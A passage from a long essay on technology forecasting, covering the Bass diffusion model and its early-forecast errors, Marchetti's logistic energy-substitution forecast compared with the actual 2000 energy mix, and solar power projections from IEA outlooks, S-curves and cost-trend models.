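A rival model gives some support for Bass's date. LaPadula, in *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics*, a 1973 paper from Bell Laboratories, fitted a curve to the share of American homes with a colour set. On that curve, ownership rose fastest in 1967 and 1968, by about seven percentage points a year, and almost as fast in 1969. The curve differs from the ownership data by up to 30%, so this evidence is not conclusive.

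In LaPadula's model, households buy colour televisions at a rate that depends on how many network programmes are in colour and on the price of the cheapest set relative to their income. LaPadula tried adding peer influence and other refinements, but left them out because the slightly better fit didn't justify the extra parameters. Colour television is therefore weak evidence that people bought because their neighbours had, even if Bass's equation describes the sales well.

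The history before 1966 is also hard to fit with the Bass model. Percentage growth in ownership slowed between 1959 and 1963, then rose again at about the time prices began to fall. In the Bass model, percentage growth in the number of owners can only decline, so no choice of p, q and m can reproduce this rise. A forecaster using the model had to decide which early years to leave out, or accept a poor fit.

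LaPadula's forecasting test was less demanding than it looks. The model, fitted to data up to 1965, produced a forecast range that contained actual ownership through 1971. But LaPadula gave it the actual prices and programming for those six years, which a forecaster in 1965 would have had to guess. The range was also wide because it allowed the underlying adoption rate to be 50% higher or lower.

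### Why forecasts fail before the peak

*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, says that the first few periods of sales are enough for "a fairly good forecast". It illustrates this with video recorders and answering machines, which both succeeded. The mathematics supports less confidence in such early forecasts than the chapter suggests.

DecisionPro describes a simple way to estimate the model from at least four sales figures. If N is the number of people who have bought so far, the Bass equation becomes:

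sales = a + bN + cN²

Here a = pm, b = q − p and c = −q/m. A forecaster can estimate a, b and c with an ordinary regression, then solve for p, q and m. As with the logistic curve, early data contain little information about the ceiling. In the Bass model, this is because most of that information is in the term cN², which is small at first.

In the earlier example with a market of 100,000 people, a = 3, b = 0.35 and c = −0.0038, counting in thousands. If c were half as large but a and b stayed the same, the market would be about 192,000.

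| Buyers so far (thousands) | Annual sales if the market is 100,000 (thousands) | Annual sales if the market is 192,000 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 46 | 11.1 | 15.1 |

With 10,000 buyers, the two markets differ by only 3% in annual sales, and the gap isn't obvious until the smaller market is at its peak.

A single bad year can also mislead a forecaster. If the true market is 192,000, a recession that cuts sales by 8% when 20,000 people have already bought will make that year's sales match those expected in the smaller market. In the model, growth eventually slows, and a weak final year suggests that the slowdown has already begun. The estimate of m can then end up only slightly above the number of people who have already bought, and it has to rise when sales recover.

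*Spare part demand forecasting in every phase* (Goldsmith and Sachs, 2025) reviews earlier work on this problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that bias in the estimates depends on how much of the sales history is missing. Putsis and Srinivasan concluded in 2000 that forecasters need to observe the peak to get stable estimates.

Goldsmith and Sachs measured the effect with simulated products, generating demand from known Bass curves with random variation. They fitted the model to the first few years of each ten-year series and forecast total demand over the remaining years. For one curve, with a peak at five years and a market of 1,000, the average error was 178% with four years of data, 47% with five and 21% with six.

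In these simulations the Bass model was exactly right, so the errors came entirely from random variation and missing data. Forecasts of real products have further errors because prices change, rivals appear and people may not behave as the equation assumes. Errors are smaller in larger markets because random variation matters less when there are more sales. With a market of 5,000, the same curve gave errors of 58%, 16% and 9%. These are much lower, but a 58% error a year before the peak would still be costly for a manufacturer.

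Goldsmith and Sachs then used nine years of monthly demand data for 175 spare parts from a car manufacturer. With the standard Bass model, the average error in forecasts of remaining demand was 65% after four years of data, 53% after five and 39% after six. These forecasts were too high on average, by 18% after four years. Modis's advice to favour the highest justified ceiling would therefore have been risky here, though it may help with series whose estimates tend to be too low.

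The spare parts are a useful test because the sample is large and each forecast can be compared with an outcome. But the test is easy in one respect, because Goldsmith and Sachs chose only parts whose demand had visibly grown, levelled off and declined. This excluded any product that failed early or kept growing for the full nine years. Demand for an exhaust manifold also probably depends more on how many cars are ageing than on imitation, so the results are better evidence about fitting the curve than about how people adopt new technology.

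### Borrowing p and q from earlier products

If a forecaster can't determine the shape of the curve from early sales, they can take it from products whose sales curves are already complete. When the new product has no sales yet, p and q can come from similar products. DecisionPro recommends estimating m separately, for example from a survey of what people intend to buy.

*DIRECTV* describes a Bass-model forecast for satellite television that, like Bass's forecast for colour television, was made before the outcome was known. In 1992, researchers combined a survey of potential customers with what the paper calls "guessing by analogy". They later compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it "quite good". But this is a single success, reported by the people who made the forecast, and firms have little reason to publish their failures.

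The choice of earlier product can change the forecast a great deal. DecisionPro's worked example, a room-temperature control unit, has p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. Those values put the peak 2.8 years after launch, compared with 6.2 years for p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. A forecaster who doesn't know which product is the better guide should give both dates, because choosing one would hide most of her uncertainty.

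The time between a product's development and its arrival on the market is known at launch and can help her choose. In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found that consumer durables with a longer gap tended to have a lower p and to take longer to reach peak sales. Adding the length of the gap to a statistical model that also used sales data significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life.

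Borrowing p and q from earlier products turns the Bass model into a reference-class method, because most of what the forecaster knows about the later years then comes from those products. The equation is a convenient way to apply that knowledge. She can also use the whole class instead of a single analogue. If she ran the model with the values for each of twenty earlier products, the spread of the resulting peak dates would show how uncertain the forecast is.

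DecisionPro warns that most published values come from successful products, so survivorship bias is a problem here too. Suppose the borrowed curve leads to 100,000 buyers, but only three in ten comparable products succeeded and the rest sold almost nothing. The average outcome is about 30,000 buyers, but the likely results are close to 100,000 or close to zero, so forecasters should report the chance of failure separately. That chance may be hard to estimate well, because DecisionPro concedes that researchers know little about how sales of failed products develop.

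A related solution for firms whose products are all still selling is to pool the products' sales histories. Goldsmith and Sachs divided each part's monthly demand by its total demand so far, to put large and small sellers on the same scale, and then fitted one Bass curve to the incomplete histories of all 175 parts.

| Years of data | Average error, standard Bass model | Average error, pooled model |
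|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 32% |
| 5 | 53% | 25% |
| 6 | 39% | 22% |

Pooling four years of data from many parts gave more accurate forecasts than using six years of data from one part. The number of parts mattered more than how similar they were. With four years of data, pooling each part with one other chosen at random gave an average error of 47%, and pooling it with 99 others gave 32%. Grouping parts with similar patterns didn't consistently improve the forecasts, probably because each group had fewer parts to pool.

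Pooling made the forecasts less erratic but did not remove their bias. After four years, the pooled forecasts were 28% too high on average, compared with 18% for the standard model. Their average error was 32%, so nearly all of the error came from overestimation. A manufacturer using these forecasts to order a final batch of each part would have ordered too many of most parts. After six years, the bias had almost disappeared.

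Goldsmith and Sachs also compared the monthly errors with those of a naive forecast that repeated the previous month's demand. A score below 1 means the model did better than the naive forecast. The standard Bass model scored 1.30 after four years, 1.00 after five and 0.82 after six, and the pooled model scored 0.94, 0.79 and 0.74. The Bass forecasts were at a disadvantage because they looked up to five years ahead, while the naive forecast looked only one month ahead. A score of 1.30 therefore doesn't show that a naive forecast over the same five years would have been better.

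In the simulations, pooling reduced error more when most of the added products had already peaked. One simulated product peaked late, after seven and a half years. Fitting it alone to five years of data gave an average error of 98%. Pooling it with four others of the same type reduced this to 63%, while pooling it with four products of different types, most of them past their peak, reduced it to 22%. The late-peaking products helped less because they were all missing the same part of their history.

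The same mixture raised the error for a product that had peaked early from 30%, when it was fitted alone, to 81%, because the product's own sales already showed the decline and the other products obscured it. A forecaster should therefore rely on the reference class at first and give a product's own sales more weight as they accumulate. Goldsmith and Sachs found that it was better to combine products with peaks at similar times than products with peaks of similar height. This is hard to apply before the peak, when the forecaster is still trying to predict its date.

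### Mobile phones and a ceiling that moves

A forecaster who borrows p and q from other products still has to estimate m, which for some products is the largest source of error. Mobile phones are the standard example. In a popular story, a forecast that AT&T received in the early 1980s drastically underestimated how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000. People usually tell the story without citing the original report, and versions differ on whether the forecast covered the United States or the world, so the size of the error is uncertain. There is also no sign in the story that the forecaster used a diffusion model, so it illustrates the risk of judging a market's size from an early product but doesn't test the Bass model.

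Early mobile phones were heavy and expensive, and a survey of who wanted one at that price would have found a small market. The number of potential buyers grew as phones became cheaper and better. The basic Bass model can't represent this growth because it holds the number of potential buyers, m, fixed from launch.

DecisionPro describes an extension of the Bass model in which the potential market, m, grows by a set percentage each year or rises when prices fall. Suppose the potential market starts at 10 million people, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. After ten years, 81% of potential buyers have bought. That is 8.1 million people if the market is fixed, but 21 million if it has grown by 10% a year to 26 million. A forecaster who was right about p, q and the initial market but assumed a fixed market would be wrong by a factor of more than two.

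The extension is easier to apply to past sales than to future ones, because a forecaster first has to predict prices or market growth over the same ten years, which may be as hard as predicting sales. The generalized Bass model, which Bass and two colleagues published in 1994, has a similar problem. It lets price cuts and advertising speed up adoption, so its forecasts depend on assumptions about both. A firm can set its own prices, but an outside forecaster has to guess them.

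A visible peak in new sign-ups doesn't reveal the ceiling either, because S-curves differ in where they put the peak. New sign-ups peak at 50% of the ceiling on a logistic curve, at 46% on the Bass curve in the example, and at 37% on the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve with a longer, slower final stage. If sign-ups for a phone network peaked when it had 20 million subscribers, these curves would imply ceilings of 40 million, 43 million and 54 million. All three could fit the data up to that point reasonably well, and would diverge clearly only as growth slowed.

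The unit of measurement can raise the ceiling again. Phone companies count subscriptions, and one person can hold several, such as one for work and another for a tablet. In many countries mobile subscriptions now outnumber people. A forecaster in the 1990s who correctly expected almost everyone to want a phone, and set the ceiling at one subscription per person, would still have set it too low for those countries.

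## The 1970s forecast of the world's energy mix

Mobile phones created a largely new market, so forecasters had to guess how big it would become. Many other technologies replace an older one, as when steelmakers switch from one kind of furnace to another. A forecaster can then measure the whole market in advance and has to predict only how the old and new technologies will share it. Researchers call this substitution, and in the 1970s they used models of it to project the world's energy supply. They concluded that natural gas would provide about half of it by 2000.

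### The Fisher–Pry model

The method came from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. If F is the new technology's share of the market, they assumed that its percentage growth is proportional to the share the old technology still holds:

(1/F)·dF/dt = α(1 − F)

This is the logistic equation with the ceiling set at 100%. Integrating it gives a straight line:

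ln(F/(1 − F)) = αt + c

The fraction F/(1 − F) is the ratio of the new technology's sales to the old one's, and in the model it grows by the same percentage every year. If a new kind of furnace makes one tonne of steel for every 19 made by the old kind, its share is 5%. If the ratio then doubles every four years, the share rises to 17% after eight years, 46% after sixteen and 63% after twenty.

The forecaster has only two constants to estimate, α and c, because the model assumes that the new technology will eventually take the whole market. This removes the need to estimate a ceiling, which is what makes logistic and Bass forecasts so unreliable before the midpoint. Fisher and Pry thought the assumption was safe once the technology had captured a few per cent of the market.

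The model was reported to fit a wide variety of past substitutions "remarkably well". *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (Marchetti, 1975) reproduced several of these examples, including water-based paint against oil-based paint and electric-arc against open-hearth steel. The plots for oxygen furnaces were straight lines in Japan, the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union, so the pattern didn't depend on one kind of economy. But the examples suffer from survivorship bias, because all of these technologies kept gaining ground.

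### From two technologies to five energy sources

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, proposed that wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power compete for a market "like different brands of soap". He published the idea in a journal article, *Primary energy substitution models* (Marchetti, 1977). *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) gave a fuller account.

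With more than two competitors, the shares can't all follow logistic curves, because they have to add up to 100%. Marchetti solved this with a rule he called "first in - first out". Sources already in decline follow falling logistic curves, and the newest sources follow rising ones. The oldest source that is still growing gets the remaining share. Once its own decline is close to a logistic curve, the model keeps it on that curve, and the next-oldest source gets the remaining share instead.

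Suppose coal has 30% of the market and is declining, while gas has 20% and is growing. Both shares change at the speed Marchetti found worldwide, at which a new source takes about 100 years to go from 1% to 50%.

| Years from start | Coal | Gas | Oil (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 14.6% | 38.5% | 46.9% |
| 40 | 6.4% | 61.1% | 32.5% |

Oil loses a third of its share here, although the forecaster has not estimated anything about oil itself. If she overestimates gas by ten points, she will underestimate oil by ten points.

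### Why the fit looked like a law

Marchetti and Nakicenovic plotted world data from 1860 to 1974, and the lines stayed almost straight through two world wars, a depression and large swings in prices. Oil's share in the United States jumped above its line around the 1930s but later returned to it. Coal had displaced wood, and oil had displaced coal, while the older fuel was still plentiful, so scarcity didn't seem to drive the changes. They wrote that the system behaved as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Marchetti replied that "laws work or don't work" when colleagues told him he should explain the pattern before using it.

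Marchetti also had better evidence than a good fit, because his method had passed holdout tests spanning decades, which few S-curves have done. He and Nakicenovic fitted the world model to data from 1900 to 1920 alone and projected it to 1970. The largest error they reported was about seven percentage points, for gas. In an earlier test, Marchetti used data from the 1930s to project oil's share of American energy to 1970 and came within 1%.

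However, these tests weren't blind, because the researchers knew how the whole period had turned out when they wrote the rules for saturation and decline, and they chose rules that worked on past cases. Also, no new energy source grew large enough during the test periods to disturb the others.

The evidence also contained fewer independent cases than it appeared to. Marchetti and Nakicenovic produced about 300 examples, but many overlapped, since American energy use is part of world energy use. If a transition takes a century, the world data cover only about two, from wood to coal and from coal to oil. Adding more yearly readings makes each line more precise without increasing the number of transitions.

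The line for wood was also partly guesswork, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no world figures for fuel wood after 1950 and treated the amount as negligible. In *Energy at the Crossroads*, the energy scientist Vaclav Smil (2006) estimated that wood, charcoal and crop residues still supplied about 10% of the world's energy, and that their use had roughly doubled during the twentieth century. The chart wrongly implied that wood had disappeared, though leaving it out made little difference to the other lines.

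### The forecast against the outcome

In a 1975 paper, Marchetti described his charts of the future as illustrations without "predictive value". By 1979, he and Nakicenovic still called their projections exploratory, but said that the model's success with past data gave "a very sound basis" for prediction. They expected coal to fade fairly quickly, gas to become very important and new sources such as solar power to remain negligible for fifty years.

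Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's 1977 forecast with the world's energy mix at the end of the century.

| Source | Forecast share, 2000 | Actual share, about 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% |
| Gas | 52% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% |
| Nuclear and all other sources | 13% | 13% |

The average error for the three fossil fuels was 18 percentage points. The model's forecast of their combined share, 87%, was almost exactly right, but its split among the three was far off. Nuclear power probably fell short of its forecast, because the actual 13% included hydropower, which the world model left out. The 1979 version more cautiously assumed 6% for nuclear power, with 10% as an alternative.

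Smil, quoted by Devezas and colleagues, describes the period after 1973 as one of "largely stable energy shares". If he is right, a naive forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the model.

The table gives a rough update to 2015 for the fossil fuels, based on production figures in Smil's *Energy and Civilization* (2017). It shows each fuel's share of the total energy from oil, coal and gas, using conversion factors of 42 gigajoules per tonne of oil, 20 per tonne of coal and 36 per thousand cubic metres of gas.

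| Fuel | Forecast, 2000 | Actual, 2000 | Actual, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 29% | 46% | 39% |
| Gas | 60% | 26% | 27% |
| Coal | 11% | 28% | 34% |

Gas had barely gained on the other two, and coal was moving in the opposite direction from the forecast. If coal had continued along Marchetti's line after 2000, it would have supplied about 5% of the world's energy by 2015. Its actual share was at least a quarter, even assuming fossil fuels had fallen to three-quarters of the total by then.

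Some of the national forecasts were worse. The model predicted that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany by 2000, and from Belgium and the Netherlands by about 1990. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found this "a bit hard to swallow" and wondered what Belgian cars would run on in 1995. They suggested methanol as one possibility and kept the forecast.

Much of the forecast's error came from natural gas. In several countries it had spread quickly at first because it could use pipes already laid for gas made from coal. If gas takes 15 years to grow from 1% to 50% of a market, it will go from 10% to 70% in ten years. If it takes 25 years, it will go from 10% to only 41% in ten years. Mistaking the slower rate for the faster one overestimates gas by 29 points, and the model takes all of them from oil. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned that early growth could be misleading because gas sometimes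 kept up its initial pace until it had 10% of the market, so Fisher and Pry's threshold of a few per cent was too low for gas.

### Oil shocks, nuclear power and China's coal

Marchetti and Nakicenovic concluded that the 1973 oil shock would not change the rates at which energy sources replaced one another, since earlier price swings had not. But this time governments and firms responded by saving energy. The United States introduced efficiency standards for vehicles, buildings and appliances. Devezas and colleagues report that American economic output per unit of energy rose by about 0.1% a year before 1970 and by about 2% a year from 1976 to 1986.

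Slower growth in demand probably also slowed substitution. A new fuel can gain share by supplying the increase when demand is rising fast, but when demand is flat, the fuel has to displace working mines and power stations that their owners have already paid for.

Nuclear power also grew much more slowly than its supporters had expected. Smil notes that in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000. He puts the actual figure at 81.5 gigawatts. Marchetti and Nakicenovic sensibly allowed for delays and assumed less nuclear power than official plans implied. But the nuclear slowdown can't explain why they overestimated gas. In their model, nuclear power competes mainly with gas, so less nuclear power would have meant an even higher forecast for gas.

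World coal output tripled between 1950 and 2000, from about 1.5 to 4.7 billion tonnes, and reached about 7.9 billion in 2015. The International Energy Agency calculates that China, India and Southeast Asia raised their share of world coal use from 58% in 2009 to 69% in 2019. Much of this growth came after 2000, so it explains coal's later strength better than it explains the error in the forecast for 2000.

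It also shows a weakness in treating the world as one market. Suppose coal supplies 10% of the energy in rich countries and 70% in poorer ones, and the poorer countries grow from 20% to 40% of world energy use. Coal's share of the world total rises from 22% to 34%, even though no country has switched back to coal. A substitution curve fitted to the world total can't predict this because it doesn't account for where demand will grow.

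### Smil's critique and the modellers' replies

Smil argues that logistic analysis may be unsuitable for long-range energy forecasts because it can't take account of changes within the system. In *Toward a New Energy History*, the historians Gross and Needham (2023) object to the same omission, describing Marchetti's chart as a picture of smooth transitions free from outside forces such as politics.

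Smil does agree with Marchetti that energy transitions are slow. He says that a new source needs decades to win even 15% to 20% of its market. So the stable shares after 1973 count against the claim that a source's early growth determines its later course, but not against the claim that transitions are slow.

In later work that Devezas and colleagues quote, Nakicenovic plotted data up to the early 1990s and still described the competition between energy sources as having "regular dynamics". Devezas and colleagues admit that reality deviated astonishingly from the forecast, but think the modellers may have chosen the wrong competitors. They suggest counting oil and gas as one source, because they come from similar places and often from the same companies. This makes the historical pattern more regular, but the forecast is still too high. Marchetti's figures give oil and gas a combined share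 of 77% in 2000, and the actual share was 62%.

They also suggest treating efficiency as an energy source. If economic output per unit of energy rises by half, they count a fuel with 45% of the market as having only 30% and assign the other 15% to efficiency. This makes some sense, because a household can buy better windows instead of more heating fuel. With efficiency included, Devezas and colleagues again find curves that look logistic.

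The adjustment doesn't make the actual shares match Marchetti's forecast. By Devezas and colleagues' measure, world output per unit of energy rose about 45% between 1970 and 2000. Dividing the actual shares by 1.45 gives oil 26%, close to the forecast, but it reduces gas to 17%, even further from the forecast 52%. Devezas and colleagues also chose the new competitor after seeing the old model fail, and they fitted their curves partly to official projections for the years up to 2020, so the good fit doesn't test the model.

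### Where substitution curves work better

The steel and paint examples were easier to forecast than world energy, partly because each involved two products that did much the same job for the same buyers, and the new one could plausibly replace the old one completely. Fuels are only partly interchangeable, as the puzzle about Belgian cars showed. A steelmaker choosing a furnace also faces a narrower decision than a country choosing its energy supply, because governments, unions and voters all have a say in the country's choice.

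A forecaster can check most of these conditions before fitting a curve. She can also wait until the new technology has outgrown any temporary advantage, such as pipes it didn't have to pay for, and test how much the forecast changes if growth slows. For forecasts several decades ahead, she needs a reason to expect the causes of the trend to persist. In its review of lessons from old energy forecasts, Berkeley Lab warns that models that only extend trends can't adjust when conditions change, because they don't identify what caused the trends.

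Some newer models include those causes. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2017) simulates how one type of car replaces another. In the model, buyers compare only the vehicles they know about, and they are more likely to know about common ones, so new types spread slowly at first and then faster. Prices, taxes and subsidies affect each comparison, so the model can estimate how a policy would speed up or delay the change. As with prices in the generalized Bass model, the forecaster still has to predict the policies.

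## Solar power: S-curves, expert outlooks and cost trends compared

In 1979 Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected solar power to remain negligible for fifty years. By 2023 it supplied 5.3% of the world's electricity, according to *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026). Solar power is an unusually good case for comparing forecasting methods because forecasters have tried S-curves, expert judgement, large simulation models and simple trends on it.

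### The International Energy Agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart of these outlooks by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each edition projected that yearly solar installations would stay roughly constant at the latest figure, but that figure had risen by the next edition. The 2018 edition's baseline even had yearly installations declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

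Annual solar installations grew almost twelvefold in ten years. The world added 51 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of capacity in 2015, according to data in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017). In October 2025, the IEA expected that year's additions to approach 600 GW, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

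The agency tells its critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. One critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that the agency uses this answer to explain away every error. The answer has some merit, because a scenario that assumes no new policies will be too low whenever governments adopt them. But the agency has described its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function", so readers could reasonably take the results as its expectations.

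The reply also doesn't explain why the errors were so uneven. *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025) describes a review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar were much too low. If the solar projections were wrong only because the scenarios weren't meant as forecasts, the demand projections should have been wrong too.

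The IEA has also had to make large corrections to its medium-term forecasts. Its 2021 forecast of that year's renewable additions was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). The agency had expected the pandemic to do more damage than it did, which explains some of the error. But the upward revisions continued, and Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports an even larger one.

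In 2025 the agency instead cut its renewables forecast for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, mainly because it expected less solar. Its long-range outlook that year projected that solar additions would average 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is again close to the current rate. A flat projection will eventually be right because installations can't grow forever, but the earlier ones didn't help predict when.

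### S-curves that levelled off too soon

Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015, when there were 433 gigawatts (GW) of wind and 229 GW of solar. Their 95% interval for the solar ceiling ran from 314 to 397 GW. They expected combined wind and solar capacity to stop growing at about 1,600 GW around 2030. In their most optimistic version, the combined ceiling was 1,800 GW.

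The IEA expected the world to add nearly 600 GW of solar in 2025, more than the logistic forecast's ceiling for total solar capacity. If yearly additions grew at a steady percentage rate from 2015 to 2025, the world ended 2025 with about 2.7 TW of solar, well above the forecast's ceiling for wind and solar combined. The table compares the logistic forecast with three simple projections from the same data.

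| Projection from data up to 2015 | World solar capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.3–0.4 TW |
| Additions stay at the 2015 level | 0.7 TW |
| Additions keep growing as in 2010–2015 | 2.3 TW |
| Total capacity keeps growing as in 2010–2015 | 7.4 TW |
| Estimated outcome | 2.7 TW |

The logistic curve gave a less accurate forecast than assuming flat additions, the assumption critics attacked the IEA for making. Assuming continued growth in additions came closest, but a forecaster in 2015 had no strong reason to choose that method, and measuring the growth from 2011 instead of 2010 would have given a forecast of only 1.4 TW.

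Hansen and colleagues relied on the falling percentage growth in capacity, which they called a clear sign of logistic growth. But percentage growth also falls when there is no ceiling. If a country starts with 100 GW and adds 10 GW every year, its growth rate drops from 10% to 5% in ten years, but its capacity can still increase indefinitely. Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, included a similar curve, which slows without ever levelling off. In a conference paper the same year, *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, Rypdal argued that the existing data gave no rational basis for choosing between logistic and exponential growth.

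Much of the slowdown also came from Europe. World solar capacity grew by 75% in 2011 but by only 29% in 2015. Europe had more than two-thirds of the world's capacity at the start of this period, and its yearly additions fell from 22 GW to under 9 GW. Capacity in the rest of the world still grew by 47% in 2015. Hansen and colleagues fitted one curve to the world total, so they mistook Europe's slump for a limit on the technology.

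They had tested their method by fitting curves to pre-1985 data on European hydropower and world nuclear power, and the predicted ceilings were within 20% of the actual ones. But by their own estimates, both technologies had already passed their midpoints by then, hydropower in the late 1960s and nuclear power in about 1982. They believed that solar had also passed its midpoint, in 2013 or 2014, but they estimated that date from the same curve as solar's ceiling.

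Their paper contained a sign that the ceiling was unstable. When they added industry forecasts for 2016 to 2020, the 95% interval for solar rose to between 665 and 851 GW, which doesn't overlap with the first interval. Such intervals allow for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. Hansen and colleagues acknowledged that new technology could change the outcome. They also suggested plausible reasons growth might slow, such as the fall in midday electricity prices as more solar comes online, but none of these implied a ceiling of 400 GW.

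### Cost as a random walk with drift

Forecasters have had more success with the cost of solar panels. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Their main contribution was to work out how large the errors in such a forecast should be.

Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. They assumed that it follows a random walk with drift:

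y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A drift of −0.10 means costs fall by about 10% a year. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the forecasts for all later years also rise by 20%, whereas a forecaster using a fixed trend line would expect the cost to return to that line.

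To forecast τ years ahead, take the latest value of y and add μτ. The estimate of μ is just the total change over the past m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last costs. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and after τ years their sum has a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². Together they give:

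variance of the error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term dominates in the near future, and the second dominates in the far future, once τ exceeds m. A longer history reduces only the second term.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and polyester fibre. They went back to each year in each series, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to twenty years ahead. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. One year's shock tended to carry over into the next, so they added a parameter, θ, for the size of this carry-over:

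variance = K²·[(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)·(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly all horizons. Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it gave the best match, so this part of the test wasn't a true holdout. The match is still some evidence for the model, because a single parameter could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once.

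The solar panel data cover 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. The forecast for 2023 is 0.82·exp(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30 per watt. The variance of the log cost is about 0.0225 × (1.87 × 13.03 − 0.90), or 0.53, so the standard deviation is 0.73. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, from the forecast divided by about 4.2 to the forecast multiplied by about 4.2.

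| Year | Median forecast, $ per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.20–1.25 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07–1.26 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02–1.13 |

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical module cost in 2023 at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The ten-year forecast was therefore about 30% too high, while a forecast of no change would have been too high by a factor of 3.5. This is only one outcome, but the forecaster couldn't have tuned the model to fit it.

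Farmer and Lafond's forecast ranges are so wide that they are of limited use to someone building a factory. They gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Narrower ranges would not have been justified, given past shocks to solar prices.

The test's main weakness is how the researchers chose the technologies. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole series. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, but a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power couldn't have known to leave it out. The formula therefore describes the errors for technologies known to improve, whereas Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

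### Experience curves

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, relates cost to cumulative production, x, instead of time:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production x cuts the cost by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20%, w is 0.32. While x grows exponentially at a rate g, the cost falls exponentially at a rate w·g, so Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast. When growth slows, Moore's law still predicts the same rate of decline, but Wright's law predicts a slower one. With w = 0.32, Wright's law predicts that the cost falls by 8% a year when cumulative production grows by 30% a year, and by 3% a year when it grows by 10%.

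*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adapted Farmer and Lafond's method to Wright's law, and Way and colleagues applied the adapted method to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (devices that make hydrogen from water). They made forecasts from a series of past dates, and most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, as expected from their wider ranges.

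These tests gave the model actual deployment figures for the years it was forecasting, much as LaPadula's colour television test used actual prices. They show that the method can estimate cost when deployment is known, which is easier than forecasting both.

Way and colleagues compared this record with 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models, large simulations of the economy and energy system that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had projected how fast the investment cost of solar would fall between 2010 and 2020. Their projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, 6% cuts it by 46%, and 15% cuts it by 80%.

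Many of these models already used Wright's law. Their builders limited how fast solar could spread and how far its cost could fall, partly to stop the models from switching to solar implausibly quickly. Actual costs later fell below those cost limits several times. A forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law without such limits was far more accurate about 2020.

Model builders have since partly caught up. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that 85% of the newer scenarios they examined still put solar costs above the researchers' own median forecast. Most of the gap came from outdated starting costs and nearly disappeared once they corrected those costs.

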